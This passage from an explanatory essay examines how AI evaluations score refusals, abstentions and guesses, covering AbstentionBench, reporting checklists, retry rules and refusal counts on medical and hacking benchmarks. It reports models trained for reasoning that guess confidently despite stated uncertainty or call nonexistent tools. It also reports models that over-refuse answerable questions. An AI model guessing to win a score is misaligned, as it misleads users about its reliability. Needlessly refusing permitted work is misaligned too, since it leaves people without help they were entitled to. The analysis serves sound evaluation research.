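*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, provides some of the best evidence on training. It contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions drawn from 20 datasets and measures how often a model abstains when it should. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. Others are mathematics problems from which the researchers removed necessary facts.

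In one comparison, versions of two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the originals, even on mathematics and science questions, which the training covered. Some reasoning versions wrote about their uncertainty while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer generally raised accuracy and lowered abstention further.

The researchers also followed Tulu 3 through its stages of training. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for answers that software could verify as correct. During that stage, it became less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions.

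The guessing argument predicts these results, since rewarding correct answers but not abstentions has the same form as scoring by strict accuracy. But the results do not isolate the cause, because training for reasoning changes a model in many ways and the comparison did not include a model given the same training with credit for abstaining. The 24% figure also comes from only two pairs of models, released in 2024 and early 2025.

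Ravikumar points to a related experiment by Yin and colleagues (2026), who trained models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The models became more likely to call software tools that did not exist or did not fit the task, although the training problems involved no tools. Ravikumar argues that the models had learned to always produce an answer, and kept doing so on tasks where they should have declined.

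Mohamadi and colleagues changed the reward itself in a 2025 experiment that Moon cites. They trained some models with one fixed penalty for errors each, and another model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. At high penalties, the fixed-penalty models did better than an external threshold, while the adjustable model responded only weakly. A reward that penalizes errors can therefore affect whether a model answers.

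Moon's own attempt shows why an adjustable model is harder to train. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions, with examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, although it should answer more often when the threshold is lower. At 75% it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 93% when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words". A version trained at four thresholds did answer less often as the threshold rose, with 64% of questions answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, but the same instruction undid its caution too.

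Hallucinations can also arise before a model is trained on scores. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model will make some errors after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a large collection of text, even if that text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They use the scoring argument to explain why later training fails to remove these errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

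The proof shows which response earns the most under a given scoring rule, and the training experiments show that rewards can change how often a model abstains. Neither shows how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from the scoring of public benchmarks. The very low refusal rates on recent medical exams are consistent with an incentive to guess, but they don't show this either, because a model that gets 95% of an exam right has few questions on which to abstain.

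Changing one benchmark would probably have little effect. If a developer compares models on ten tests and nine reward guessing, a model that abstains well will gain on one test and lose on the rest. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests isn't enough and that the mainstream benchmarks should change their scoring rules.

### When a refusal is the worse result

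Penalty scoring also has a weakness, because a user who needs an answer gains nothing from a refusal. A programmer with good tests can easily discard a wrong program, so a guess with a 30% chance of working is welcome and the right penalty is close to zero. A doctor who must choose between two treatments today may prefer an answer that is 60% likely to be right over no answer. But a penalty of 4 may be too low for a parent who will act on advice about a child's dose without checking it.

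Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect its likely harm, and that this harm varies too much between uses for a benchmark to capture. They propose stating a threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one, because a model can then adapt to it. Moon's results show that models still adapt poorly.

A model can also abstain too much. In the tests by Pan and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4.1 got 34% of the SimpleQA questions right and about 60% wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%, got 9% right and got about 6% wrong. With a penalty of 1, Claude Sonnet 4 would score about +3% and GPT-4.1 about −26%, even though Claude Sonnet 4 gave roughly a quarter as many right answers. Both models are from 2025, but with a penalty of k, any model with an answered-only accuracy below k/(k + 1) would improve its score by refusing everything.

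Some abstentions are mistakes. In the retrieval test by Do Rosario and colleagues, 11% of CustomGPT.ai's abstentions outside the canaries came after its search had found sources it could cite. In earlier pilot runs, the extracts already contained the correct answer in about a third of the product's failures.

Penalty scoring also gives every kind of refusal a zero, so a safety block scores the same as an honest "I don't know" and better than a wrong answer. At k = 4, a filter that blocked every question on which a model was less than 80% accurate would raise the product's score, even if it blocked them for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Yet the argument about guessing applies only to abstentions, because no incentive can make a model answer a question that a separate filter has blocked.

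## What must a report state for its score to be interpreted?

A chatbot that scores 68% on a 200-question exam may have got 64 questions wrong, or it may have got 34 wrong and refused 30. Readers can tell which only if the evaluator publishes the number of wrong answers and the number of refusals. They can then also work out the score under another scoring rule.

### The smallest useful set of facts

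The table below gives the necessary facts for an invented study. The first-attempt results come from chatbot A in the earlier examples, and the other details are new.

| Fact | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| First attempts | 136 correct, 34 wrong, 30 refused, no other non-answers |
| Kinds of refusal | 12 policy refusals, 10 abstentions, 8 safety blocks |
| Number of runs | One |
| Technical retries | Same prompt resent up to twice after a time-out; needed for 3 questions |
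| Retry rule | One follow-up prompt after each policy refusal, in the same chat; none after any other response |
| Exact follow-up text | "This is a practice exam question. Please choose A, B, C or D." |
| Results of the follow-up | 7 correct, 3 wrong, 2 still refused |
| Access route | API, standard account, no system prompt, no fallback model |
| Model and version | ExampleChat 4, version of 1 October 2026 |
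| Date of test | 12 October 2026 |

The last three rows identify the system that was scored. The counts in the other rows are enough to calculate at least five different scores.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as wrong | 136/200 | 68% |
| Leave out all refusals | 136/170 | 80% |
| Leave out only safety blocks | 136/192 | 70.8% |
| Accept answers after the follow-up prompt | 143/200 | 71.5% |
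| Deduct a point for each wrong answer | (136 − 34)/200 | 51% |

Calculating the third score requires a count of each kind of refusal as well as the total. This score would suit someone who wants to count the model's own refusals against it, but not those made by a separate filter.

If a study asks each question several times, readers need the result for each question on each run, because they can't calculate a majority vote or pass@k from totals alone. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* asked Copilot and Gemini every question three times, and Gemini refused some questions once, some twice and some all three times. A total of three refusals could mean that Gemini never answered one question or that it refused three questions once each.

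### What the guidelines require

Two reporting guidelines cover much of this information for medical studies. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) introduced the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems that covers a whole paper, from title to data sharing. They developed it with a survey of 531 people and a panel of 48.

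MI-CLEAR-LLM is narrower and focuses on how researchers chose, accessed and prompted the model. Its first version, from 2024, was mainly for tests through web interfaces. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) extended it to APIs and to models that researchers run on their own computers.

| Fact | CHART | MI-CLEAR-LLM, 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
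| Refusals | No checklist item; a diagram has a box for "missing or invalid" responses | No item |
| Repeated queries | Any evaluation of reproducibility; a diagram has a box for their number | Number of attempts, how the responses were combined and why, and how consistent they were |
| Prompts | All study prompts | Exact text of representative prompts, and a full record if feasible |
| Follow-up prompts | A diagram has a box for their number | No separate item |
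| Technical retries | No item | No item |
| Access route | Yes | Yes, with the reason for choosing it |
| Version and date | Yes, plus the city and country | Yes, with the date for proprietary models |
| Full responses | Yes | No item |

CHART's companion paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), goes further on refusals than the checklist. It notes that a chatbot may decline a medical question or list options without choosing one, and suggests follow-up prompts, applied the same way to every model. Some models will still give only a disclaimer, so authors should explain how they score such responses, preferably in a protocol written before the test, and how their statistics handle missing data.

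The companion paper also includes extracts from a made-up study of appendicitis advice, in which the researchers count a response without a clinical decision as incorrect. The chatbot gets 58 of 60 cases right, and the extracts describe both errors as advice against surgery, so a reader can tell that neither was a refusal. Another extract is less helpful because it mentions follow-up prompts "when needed" during prompt development without saying when they were needed. The paper warns that its extracts illustrate how to fill in the checklist and are not models of good method.

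MI-CLEAR-LLM gives stronger guidance on repeated queries. Park and colleagues want researchers to state whether they scored the first response, an average, a majority vote or any correct answer, and to explain why. They quote one published study that scored the first of three sessions and used the other two to check consistency. Another counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis appeared in any of five repetitions. Without these details, a reader might take both scores for the same kind of accuracy.

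A study could satisfy every item of MI-CLEAR-LLM without mentioning refusals. Under CHART, a reader could count refusals in the published responses, but only by grading those responses again. One more line in either checklist, requiring studies to report refusals by kind and by attempt, would fix this.

Neither guideline is compulsory unless a journal requires it, and researchers now have others to choose from. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen (2026) published another international checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, in February 2026.

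### How often studies comply

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) checked 246 radiology papers published between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the end of 2024.

| Information | Papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 246 (100%) |
| Full prompts | 101 (41.1%) |
| Date of access | 88 (35.8%) |
| Exact version | 68 (27.6%) |
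| Number of attempts | 56 (22.8%) |

The number of attempts was given in 56 papers and missing from 190. Of the 56, only five reported a single attempt and 51 reported more than one. Of those 51, 42 explained how the responses were combined and 28 included an analysis of how well they agreed. Suh and colleagues did not check whether papers reported refusals.

Reporting did not improve after the first specialised checklists appeared. The share of papers that reported full prompts fell from 51.6% before 25 July 2024, when one such checklist came out, to 30.3% afterwards. The later papers cover only about five months, and researchers probably finished many of them before they could have read any checklist. The review ends before CHART and the MI-CLEAR-LLM update, so it does not measure their effect.

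Other reviews found similar gaps. Huo and colleagues reviewed 137 studies of chatbot health advice from before CHART, and fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* cites an analysis of leading medical journals in which only 15.1% of studies adequately described how they handled random variation. An October 2026 review, *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, concluded that differences in prompts, model versions and pass/fail reporting still make exam studies hard to compare.

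Some researchers have started to use CHART. The May 2026 test of vegetarian and vegan advice, *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, came with a completed checklist. It also specified that it compared products as users see them, not the underlying models.

### Technical retries and second chances

If a request times out, the evaluator has no response to score, so sending the same prompt again still gives the chatbot only one chance at the question. An unreadable response is a harder case, because the model has answered but software cannot extract the answer. Asking again draws a new response, which may contain a different answer.

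*Sino-US-DrugQA* (Fu, Chen and Lu, 2026) allowed retries for both reasons. On 22 July 2026, the researchers gave four models 11,444 multiple-choice questions about American and Chinese drug regulations. Each model had to name one of the options and reply in JSON, a structured format that software can read. The testing software allowed up to five retries. The researchers scored any response that was still invalid after the retries as wrong and divided each model's number of correct answers by 11,444.

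| Model | Correct | Still unreadable | Strict accuracy | Accuracy on readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9,891 | 0 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9,828 | 106 | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 9,757 | 14 | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Max | 9,523 | 6 | 83.2% | 83.3% |

The last column is not in the paper but can be calculated from its published counts. Gemini scores higher than GPT in that column. Gemini would have matched GPT on strict accuracy if 63 of its 106 unreadable responses had been correct. The gap was small, and Fu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models (adjusted p = 0.149).

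As with retrying only refusals, the software never replaced a readable wrong answer. But a refusal written in ordinary prose also fails a JSON check, so a model that declined a question could have had five more chances to answer it under a rule meant for formatting errors. The results table lists the remaining failures, but not how many retries each model used or whether any of those failures were refusals.

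An evaluator can avoid this by saving the first response and reading it before asking again. If it contains a clear answer in the wrong format, a person or a more tolerant program can score it without a retry. If it contains a refusal, the retry rule for refusals applies. Only time-outs, lost connections and incomplete responses then need a technical retry, and the evaluator can report how many of each occurred.

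### Refusals beside the score

Sometimes one sentence about refusals is enough. In February 2025, for an audit published in *BMJ Open*, researchers asked five chatbots 50 health questions each, designed to steer them towards misinformation. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, the only refusals among the 250 requests were two by Meta AI, one about anabolic steroids and the other about alternative cancer treatments.

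Those details show that Meta AI refused 4% of its questions and the other four chatbots refused none. They also show that refusals hardly affected the main result, that 49.6% of responses were problematic. Leaving out the two refusals would lower that figure to 49.2% if the raters counted them as problematic, or raise it to 50.0% if they counted them as acceptable.

When refusals are common, each score needs its own refusal count. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran each model three times on each of Cybench's 39 hacking challenges, for 117 runs per model. They counted refusals as failures in the pass@1 score and listed the number of refusals in the same table, which serves much the same purpose as Vals AI's two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

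| Model | Pass@1 | Refused runs | Success rate without refused runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | 100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 | Undefined |

GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 77 of the 78 runs it did not refuse, but without the refusal column, a reader might conclude that it was worse at hacking than Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 refused every run before taking any action, and Kassianik and colleagues describe its zero as the result of a policy filter, not as evidence that it lacks the ability.

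The last column depends on what counts as a refusal. Kassianik and colleagues used software that counted a run as a refusal if it reported a content filter, or if a message took no action and contained a phrase expressing apology, inability or policy. The phrase matching, which they call a heuristic, might also catch a model that gave up with "I am unable to find the answer", and dropping that run would treat a real failure as missing data.

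The paper counts refusals differently on its second benchmark, BOTS v1, than on Cybench. In BOTS v1, models investigate a recorded cyberattack, and a run is flagged if the model refuses at any point, even if it later answers correctly. Claude Fable 5 had five flagged runs out of 93 but only four wrong final answers, so at least one flagged run ended with a correct answer. Subtracting these refusals from the total, as the Cybench table allows, would give the wrong result. Readers can avoid that mistake because the paper defines both counts.

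Kassianik and colleagues kept technical failures separate from refusals. MiniMax M3 had six technical failures on Cybench, including four runs that timed out until no retries were left. All six counted as failures in its score of 76.5%, which would be about 81% without them.

A second test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why a report should describe the access route in more detail than "API". Around 20 July 2026, the researchers' account passed the first level of OpenAI's Trusted Verification, and Sol's Cybench score then rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Both scores are within the range that was possible given the first test's results, from 9.4% to 100%.

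Verification may not explain the whole change. GPT-5.6 Luna's Cybench score fell from 79.5% to 72.6% between the two tests, and all three GPT-5.6 models did worse on BOTS v1. Kassianik and colleagues point out that the date and OpenAI's systems may also have changed. The testing software's logs did not include the account's status, so the researchers had to add it themselves.
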